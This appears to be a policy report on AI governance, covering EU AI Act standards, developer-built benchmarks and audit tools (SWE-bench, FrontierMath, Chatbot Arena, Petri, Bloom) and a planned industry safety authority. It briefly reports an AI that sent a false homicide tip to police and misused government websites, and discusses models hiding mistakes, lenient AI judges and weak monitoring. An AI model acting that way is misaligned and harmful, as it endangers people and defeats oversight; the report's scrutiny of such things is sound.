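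Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their technical knowledge. Requiring experts only to disclose their employers and clients would avoid that problem.

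A group of academics has proposed a "twin track" plan that would give the Commission more control without excluding industry. Under the plan, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards that support digital laws. The academics think the present system works well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety.

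### Rights and the 2024 court ruling

Harmonised standards used to deal with questions such as how easily a toy catches fire, for which engineers can agree on a test. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell have observed that the AI Act is the first law to use these standards as evidence that a product respects fundamental rights. Parliaments and courts normally decide questions such as how much more often a hiring tool may wrongly reject women than men, and they are accountable to the public in ways that a standards committee is not. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) announced an inquiry into how the Commission keeps the adoption of these standards transparent, inclusive and accountable.

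The Commission reviews every standard before listing it, and the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that this is a real safeguard. The review is less effective against rules that are lawful but weak, because the Commission can check whether a standard fits the Act but has no exact definition of "acceptable" to compare it with.

Public scrutiny could help, and the EU's Court of Justice has made some of it possible. In *Public.Resource.Org*, decided on 5 March 2024, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. There is therefore an overriding public interest in disclosing them, and the Commission must release them on request. Standards bodies sell these documents, and the German edition of EN 18286 from DIN (2026) costs at least €149.80.

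The Commission interprets the ruling as covering a standard only after it is listed, not the drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. A letter in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. The public can therefore read the finished standard but may not be able to find out who proposed a lenient clause or what stricter wording it replaced.

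The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and called the Commission's review of the standards meaningful. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

### Unequal presence and its effects

Industry's greater presence is well documented, at least in the national committees, but its effect on the standards is less certain. The best evidence of leniency concerns the international texts that JTC 21 often starts from. In late 2024, more than a third of its planned standards were highly similar to international ones, and companies employed six of the seven known editors of those texts. An expert involved in both the European and international committees said that industry lobbying often limited the international standards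 to recommendations, because firm requirements cost companies money. European drafters then had to add the requirements themselves. They did so for quality management, which suggests that they can correct a lenient starting text.

The argument that standards entrench established companies is mostly theoretical. Drafting often begins with a call for contributions, and Shrishak explained that companies submit their internal policies because a standard close to a company's own policy is easy for it to follow. A newcomer without such a policy would have more to change. But a finished standard also gives a small company a ready-made method, while a large one can pay lawyers to interpret the Act without it. The delay in finishing the standards may have hurt small companies more than strict standards would have. The amending law also simplified small companies' paperwork. None of this shows how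 much it costs a small company to follow EN 18286 compared with a large one.

Better records would make it easier to tell whether one company's interests had shaped a standard. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so the European Commission cannot look up their employers.

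## Evaluation and audit tools built or paid for by AI developers

The European standards cover products such as hiring software. The American state laws let developers choose which tests to use for the dangers of frontier models. Developers write some evaluations themselves, pay other organisations to write more, and pick others from a large public stock, to which governments and nonprofits also contribute. Most evaluations begin as ways to compare products or guide research. They become governance instruments when a safety framework or a law makes a duty depend on the score.

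### From a test score to a safeguard

SWE-bench is a 2023 test of programming ability. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. The model receives a real project's code and a fault report, and has to write a fix. Hidden automatic tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy under its Preparedness Framework.

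A builder's interests can influence a test through the choice of tasks. SWE-bench draws on 12 projects, all in Python, so a model could do badly on it and still be good at breaking into computers. Scoring matters just as much. In one task, the hidden tests required an exact warning message that the bug report never mentioned, so they would fail almost any correct fix. Grading this strict makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

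The tester also decides how hard to try to draw out the model's ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model's score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets it search files, run code and try again. On an easier version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7 per cent of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3 per cent with a better one. If a framework required stronger safeguards at 20 per cent, whether GPT-4 needed them would depend on which scaffold was used. A developer could avoid the safeguards by putting little work into the scaffold, without falsifying anything. The developer may also have a good idea of how its next model will score when it sets the threshold.

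Developers usually want to advertise high scores, which discourages them from understating a model's programming ability. This incentive is much weaker for tests about weapons, because few customers look for a high score there.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI set out to repair the coding benchmark SWE-bench by having 93 software developers check 1,699 of its tasks, with three people reviewing each one. Reviewers found vague descriptions in 38.3 per cent of the tasks and tests that might reject a correct answer in 61.1 per cent. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 per cent of them. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

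The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16 per cent on the old version to 33.2 per cent on the new one. Part of the rise came from the new version having more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. The repair made OpenAI's product look better, but it also made any safeguard tied to the score more likely to apply, so it is weak evidence of the company's motives.

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had often failed. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so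 a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84 per cent.

Some models had already seen answers to tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them used information from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, urged other developers to stop too, and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

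OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within a year. A day after the recommendation, a programmer reported in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15 to 24 per cent of the test's tasks were unsolvable and that its maintainers had not replied to a warning. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. By the time OpenAI audited the test, the top score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which retracts the recommendation, estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken.

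OpenAI seems not to have acted out of self-interest, since it published the flaws in a test it had helped to build, along with evidence against its own model. The greater worry is that the industry looked to one of the companies being tested to announce when the test was no longer useful. The replacement OpenAI first recommended was also faulty.

Developers also had some freedom in how they ran the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels it "Flawed", notes that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that solves 357 tasks scores 74.8 per cent out of 477 but 71.4 per cent out of 500. There can be good technical reasons to leave tasks out, but a three-point gap could move a model across a threshold.

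### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

Outsiders did not know who had paid for the FrontierMath test when the research institute Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. The test is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take an expert hours or days. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of them, up from a previous best of 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A new version of Epoch AI's paper, published the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

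A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the change, and Epoch AI then explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the problems and solutions except a reserved set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but could not give the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the contributing mathematicians knew none of this.

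Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the secrecy a mistake and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Several people who replied to the post thought this agreement didn't address the main concern. A company that holds the questions and answers can test dozens of experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score, all without training on the problems, and OpenAI's rivals could not do this with FrontierMath.

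The reserved set was meant to settle such doubts. It would contain 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see, but Epoch AI was still finalising it a month after the o3 announcement. OpenAI would own these problems too and could read the questions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that a proper check needed problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. The set would expose a fraud, but it was too small to detect a modest advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25 per cent, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily fall anywhere from 13 to 37 per cent.

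When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent, compared with the roughly 25 per cent OpenAI had reported. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) presented the gap as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing power at run time, or a different selection of problems (180, against Epoch AI's 290). The selection can't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's figure corresponds to about 45 correct answers, and if the released model had solved those same 45 and failed all 110 other problems, it would still have scored nearly 16 per cent. The released model also used less computing power than the one OpenAI had tested in December, so the gap is better evidence that a headline score may describe a model the public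 can't buy than that OpenAI cheated.

Epoch AI found and published this result despite OpenAI's funding. Elon Musk's company xAI later paid it to test Grok 4, and it published a score of 2 per cent on the hardest problems. Epoch AI has also compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the results of its own tests. Most agreed closely, and systematic exaggeration was rare. A developer's money therefore need not corrupt a result, but the FrontierMath contract, unlike funding alone, gave OpenAI an advantage its competitors lacked.

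Even after the controversy, OpenAI still has the advantage of exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI released this revised version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI also sells access to the programs that check solutions to a newer collection of unsolved problems, described in its *FrontierMath*, but it has promised to offer them on uniform terms and never exclusively.

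### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began as a university project, rates models by visitors' votes, so it has no answer key that could leak. Each visitor asks a question and picks the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns millions of these votes into ratings much like those in chess. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers had entered many unreleased versions of a model and published only the best. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

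Testing many versions helps even if they are all equally good, because votes involve luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the operator, correctly replied that the first pair of ratings had overlapping margins of error, but a company that publishes only the higher rating is taking advantage of that error. The more serious dispute was over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions, after 3,000 votes.

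Most of the disagreement comes down to one quantity, the spread of the ratings. If ratings vary around an average with standard deviation σ, then on average

best of 20 ≈ average + 1.9σ

best of 50 ≈ average + 2.2σ

A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a spread (σ) of about 27, and a gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies a spread of about 5. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, the simulation behind the lower figure used identical models, so it measures only luck. The note also criticizes the spread Singh and colleagues chose as arbitrary. Real versions of a model do differ, and Arena argues that helping a company find its best one is a benefit. But the version voters like best may not be best at anything else, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

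The larger companies also collected more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena's test data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with open weights shared 29.7 per cent. In their experiment, training a model on Arena data raised its success rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena replied that this result is weak evidence about ratings from human voters, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge.

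Most of the team behind the paper worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. A competitor found the flaw, as with Anthropic's criticism of OpenAI's cap. Arena disputed the charge of a secret policy, pointing out that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. But it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules were not fully clear.

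In May 2025, LMArena, as the organisation was then known, adopted a policy that does say so (LMArena, 2025). The policy also labels a rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer tested more than 10 versions at once, so a developer that tests exactly 10 avoids the label. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on the number of versions, perhaps three, and for the publication of every score. LMArena did agree to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

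No law relies on Chatbot Arena, but selective reporting would work just as well on a safety test for dangerous capabilities, where developers want a low score. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20 per cent of the time and the test has 50 questions. A developer that tested 10 equally capable versions and published only the lowest score would report about 11 per cent on average. Requiring developers to register every test before running it would prevent this and cost little.

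### Models that audit other models

Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom use AI models for most of the work of writing tests and judging results, whereas people wrote the problems in SWE-bench and FrontierMath and people vote in the Arena. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. A researcher gives it a short instruction, such as to find out whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer. An auditor model then invents a situation, plays the user, and supplies made-up results when the tested model tries to read a file or send an email. It can also go back and try another approach. Finally, a judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it for deception, flattery and other faults.

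Bloom, which followed in December 2025, examines a single behaviour in more depth. The researcher describes the behaviour, and models work out what it would look like, invent scenarios that might provoke it, run them and judge the results. Bloom then estimates how often the behaviour occurs and how serious it is.

Anthropic launched Petri with results for 14 models and 111 instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the safest, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The ranking may well be correct, but Anthropic had written the instructions, chosen the faults to score and built the winning model. A judge model from the Claude family might also score other Claude models too leniently.

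For the launch of Bloom, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores were closest to theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean that the judge put the conversations in exactly the same order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. This is reasonable evidence that a good judge can replace a human reader, but a rank correlation can miss favouritism. Suppose people score two conversations with Claude at 2 and 6 for misconduct, and two with a rival at 4 and 8. If the judge scores each Claude conversation one point lower, Claude's average falls from 4 to 3, but the correlation is still 1 because the order of the four conversations does not change.

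Researchers have measured self-preference directly, but mostly in judgements of writing. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) compared AI judges with human ones and found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers by about 10 per cent and an early Claude by about 25 per cent, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The study had too little data to establish that this was bias. A year later Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that the better a model could recognise its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

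This evidence is thin on whether a judge model is lenient towards deception by related models. The models studied are old, and a preference for a model's own prose is different from leniency towards deception. One of the four behaviours in Bloom's first set of results was a model's tendency to favour itself when making a choice, but Bloom measured this in the model under test, not the judge. Leniency would be easy to test directly by giving the same conversations to judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and checking whether each scores models from its own family more favourably. A regulator that planned to rely on such scores should insist on this test.

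### Evaluations presented as standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object mainly to the authority that companies gain from writing evaluations, and less to any particular test. They describe technical standards as resting on consensus among experts, usually under a recognised body. In other industries, experts first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it. AI companies have reversed this order by releasing a test first, often without consulting anyone outside the company, and describing it in the language of standards. The company then seems to be an expert on the test's subject, such as child safety or elections, because it wrote the test.

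Abdu and Jacobs point out that the same score can serve as advertising, as safety evidence and as an argument for or against regulation. Because there is no agreed set of tests, a company can choose the ones that suit it. LMArena's marketing fits this description well. Midha (2025) called its evaluations "the de facto standard" in *Investing in LMArena*, an announcement from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that LMArena has since reached that valuation and that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. A standards body with these customers would at least have to answer questions about its ties to them.

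The essay relies on what companies and governments have said, so it can show how they talk about tests but not whether the tests are lenient. Some of its readings are strained. It presents Dario Amodei's testimony to the US Senate as a case for delaying regulation, but the passage it quotes says only that the science of testing AI is in its infancy and needs funding. The essay proposes that the public and experts in the relevant harms help decide what an acceptable system is before anyone writes the test. That is sensible, though the committees writing European AI standards were supposed to work roughly this way and were slow and full of industry representatives. Abdu and Jacobs accept that standards have long had this problem.

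Open tools partly answer the objection, because people outside the company can check and change them. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on that benchmark and fixed faults in the shared testing software. The programmer who found the unsolvable tasks could inspect them without anyone's permission. If a regulator or OpenAI distrusted Petri, it could replace Anthropic's instructions, list of faults and judge. Open tools also make entrenchment less likely, because they give small developers audit tools they could not have afforded to build.

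Publishing a test can let its tasks end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench. Keeping the test secret protects against this, but then few people can check it for mistakes. FrontierMath had errors in 42 per cent of its problems for a year and a half, and outsiders can't rerun the internal tests in Anthropic's capability index. Petri partly avoids this dilemma because its auditor invents a new conversation each time, although a developer could still train a model to score well with the published judge.

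A regulator would also need staff who could modify Petri. If it ran the tool as supplied, it would be adopting Anthropic's view of which faults matter, and it would still need the developer's permission to test a model before release. Petri's code also does not specify what score should trigger a safeguard, which is the decision Abdu and Jacobs most want to take away from the companies.

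## The standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

So far each frontier developer has mostly decided alone which test scores should trigger a safeguard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now want to make some of these decisions together through a private organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set common rules for testing powerful models. They are copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its own members. FINRA polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, but no agency would supervise the planned AI authority.

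### From an essay to a private authority

The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published on 14 July 2026, called for an American standards body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States.

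Under this proposal, a model would count as "frontier", regardless of its training compute, if it scored high enough on benchmarks that the standards body chose and regularly updated. Benchmarks could catch small distilled models that a compute threshold misses, but a developer whose model was near the benchmark cutoff would have a reason to make it score badly. Hassabis expects frontier status to carry prestige, which would give developers a reason to score well. Models below the cutoff, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

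The proposal's plan for writing the safety tests is less reassuring. The standards body would first develop them in consultation with the frontier developers. Only "eventually" would it gain the skill to write held-out tests, which developers have not seen and so cannot tune their models to pass. The essay gives no date for this. Until then, the companies under review would help decide which dangers the tests look for.

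According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's plan, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". But Dario Amodei preferred the aviation model that Anthropic had already proposed, in which a federal agency could block releases. Altman wanted a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis's plan gave industry the largest role of the three.

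Hassabis hoped to have the body working "before year-end" and told Axios that talks with the administration were going well (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In August, the White House and the leading companies agreed on a separate voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Smaller developers were unhappy that Washington kept its rules private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

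Federal oversight of the new body then stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

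According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The founders had considered several well-known people for chief executive but had not set out what the authority could do to a company that failed a test, hid an incident or refused to take part. Without enforcement powers, the authority could not stop a member from ignoring even a strict standard.

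The companies asked for supervision first, which is some evidence that they did not want to escape it, but this does not make the result any safer. Hassabis had proposed voluntary tests as a first stage before legally required ones, and the planned authority keeps the voluntary tests without any law to make testing mandatory.

### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September, five days after the plan became public, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, which Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length, makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then lists "four layers of controls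 and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
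4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer has the same weakness as the Illinois audit, which mostly checks a company against its own framework. If a company designs a monitor to review only 2 per cent of its AI agents' actions, an auditor who confirms that figure can report that the monitor operates as intended.

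The reports also go only to a committee of the company's own directors, and the four layers include no duty to publish them or send them to the government. Independent directors can be a real check on a chief executive. But they owe their duties to the company, and they may see a finding that delays a valuable product quite differently from the people the product would endanger.

The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps to design a company's safety controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then issues a favourable report. The accord would not rule this out. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the omission is clear from the accord's text. Desai would require auditors to have minimum qualifications,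 disclose commercial ties before they begin, state what they left out and have their work reviewed by outsiders.

The planned authority could fill this gap, since one of its tasks would be to certify auditors. But three of the signatories would then fund the organisation that decides who is fit to audit them. If it certified only firms that accepted a narrow scope, the public would learn little even from honest audits.

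Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal duties, although it acknowledges that governments might later write the measures into law. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

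The voluntary approach was soon tested when Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. Its new Super Intelligence Force warned that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The statement covered only what a company does after an incident. It also shows how quickly the administration can change its position, which makes it hard for anyone, including the signatories, to rely on the accord.

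### How FINRA is built

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, watches markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who sell securities and settles disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The industry therefore pays for its own regulator, but three other features of FINRA limit how much influence it gains by doing so.

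Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, and a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. FINRA can also fine or suspend firms and bar individuals from the industry.

Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, and FINRA's by-laws reserve some industry seats for small firms so that the largest cannot fill them all.

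Most important, FINRA drafts its own rules, but a public agency, the SEC, has the final say over them. FINRA files a proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it, invites comments and then decides whether it is consistent with securities law. Some routine changes take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, inspect the organisation and hear appeals against its penalties.

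| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Participation | Required by law for almost all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary, later required for sale in the US | No legal duty |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly industry | AI developers |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with SEC review | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The authority |
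| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market once tests are mandatory | Not set out |

Compulsory membership also makes it harder for members to use their funding as leverage. Suppose the AI authority needed $300 million a year and its three founders paid equal shares. A founder that disliked a test result could threaten to leave, which would cut the budget by a third. A brokerage firm cannot credibly threaten FINRA this way, because leaving would end the firm's business and FINRA has more than 3,000 other members to fund it. Even if no founder ever made the threat, the AI authority's staff would be aware of the risk whenever they had to fail a founder's model.

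Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that self-regulation works in the securities industry only because the SEC oversees it, and that the AI authority has no equivalent overseer. This gives the SEC slightly too much credit for how well self-regulation works in securities.

### FINRA's record as an enforcer

FINRA punishes hundreds of firms and individuals in a typical year, but its enforcement has been uneven. In 2014 the law professor Andrew Tuch examined its disciplinary record and found that it had rarely sanctioned investment bankers for misconduct when advising on mergers, although its rules require high standards of commercial honour from everyone it licenses. Courts had criticised some of these bankers for serious conflicts of interest during those years, so the low number of cases probably doesn't mean that they behaved well. It is more likely that FINRA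 concentrated on brokers who sell to ordinary investors and left the most prestigious part of the business largely alone.

FINRA's best-known failure involved Allen Stanford, whose companies fraudulently sold investors about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that at least five sources had given its predecessor credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Staff held back partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore covered by the rules. An AI regulator could make the same kind of mistake with a dangerous model that fell just below the "frontier" benchmark.

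The SEC did no better in that case. Its inspector general found in 2010 that staff in its Fort Worth office had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997. Public supervision of a private regulator therefore provides a second chance to catch an error, but the public regulator can miss it too.

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to study the people it licenses. They found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of that group found another job in the industry within a year. These figures suggest that the system is fairly forgiving. The study was possible only because FINRA lets the public look up an adviser's disciplinary history. If the AI authority kept incident reports confidential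 among its members, nobody could carry out a comparable study of AI developers.

The evidence on entrenchment is weaker. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it began in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. The cost of complying with its rules probably drove out some small brokers, but mergers, the financial crisis and a shift to other kinds of investment advice also reduced the number of firms. The concern is easier to see in AI, which has only a handful of leading companies. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification, while start-ups do not.

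Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most small companies, but the burden would fall on a company like Cohere if it reached the frontier. A voluntary certificate can also become compulsory in practice without any law. If banks and government departments bought only from certified developers, a newcomer would have to meet standards that its three largest competitors wrote.

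### Why rivals need permission to write rules together

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, made that complaint two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan. The Straits Times reports that Gomez accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with all three companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome, as they do, but his charge raises a real legal problem.

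The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Most joint standards are lawful because they make products safer or easier to combine. But an agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models until all had passed a test would look much like an agreement to restrict supply. A shared limit on perplexity would be an agreement not to improve a product. The companies could defend either agreement on safety grounds, but American courts generally ask whether an agreement harms competition, and have been unwilling to accept public safety as a reason to limit it.

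Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from using a standards body to shut out competitors, as steel conduit makers did in 1980. A private association that wrote the model electrical code for the United States was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed 394 to 390. Many state and local governments adopted the code as law, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of much of the market. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, a steel conduit maker, was not immune from antitrust law merely because it had acted through a standards body whose code governments usually followed.

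The steel makers said they were worried about fire, and some of them may have been. Their vote doesn't show their motives, just as a large company's support for strict audits doesn't show why it supports them. The same problem would arise if the AI authority ruled that nobody could safely publish the weights of a frontier model. There are serious arguments for such a rule, but it would also remove the free alternatives to what the authority's founders sell.

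According to Austin, the frontier companies spent the weeks before the accord calling antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The accord seems to offer them a way around that law, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and the president signed it. Austin calls this "a soft antitrust waiver". The waiver is fragile because state attorneys general and injured competitors can still bring antitrust cases even if the president discourages federal agencies from suing, and a future administration could take a different view of the same meetings.

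The present administration could also still act against the companies. Trump had earlier threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, disclosed an investigation into several signatories, and Trump soon appointed him to the Super Intelligence Force. The investigation concerns harm to consumers, but the FTC also enforces antitrust law. Austin worries that officials could approve the coordination they like and use antitrust law to punish any that slows development. On that view, the authority could probably agree on a test for chemical weapons without trouble but would take a risk by agreeing on a pause.

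An exemption passed by Congress would be more secure, and its scope would matter a great deal. Sharing test methods and incident warnings does little harm to competition and may hardly need an exemption, but agreeing on release dates or capability limits almost certainly does. A 2004 law already reduces the damages that standards bodies may have to pay, provided they notify the government of their work and follow an open and balanced process. The law does not protect the companies that take part, and an authority run by three developers would have trouble meeting the requirement for an open and balanced process.

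The securities industry solved the problem by linking antitrust immunity to supervision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed members of the exchange to fix their commissions, which would ordinarily clearly violate antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC power to review them. By then the SEC had decided to end fixed commissions, and they disappeared that year. Investors lost the protection of antitrust law, but they had an agency that could strike down the arrangement. If Congress exempted the AI authority without putting an agency above it, the public would lose the ability to challenge the authority's rules in court and get no agency review in return.

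### Independence from companies and from the president

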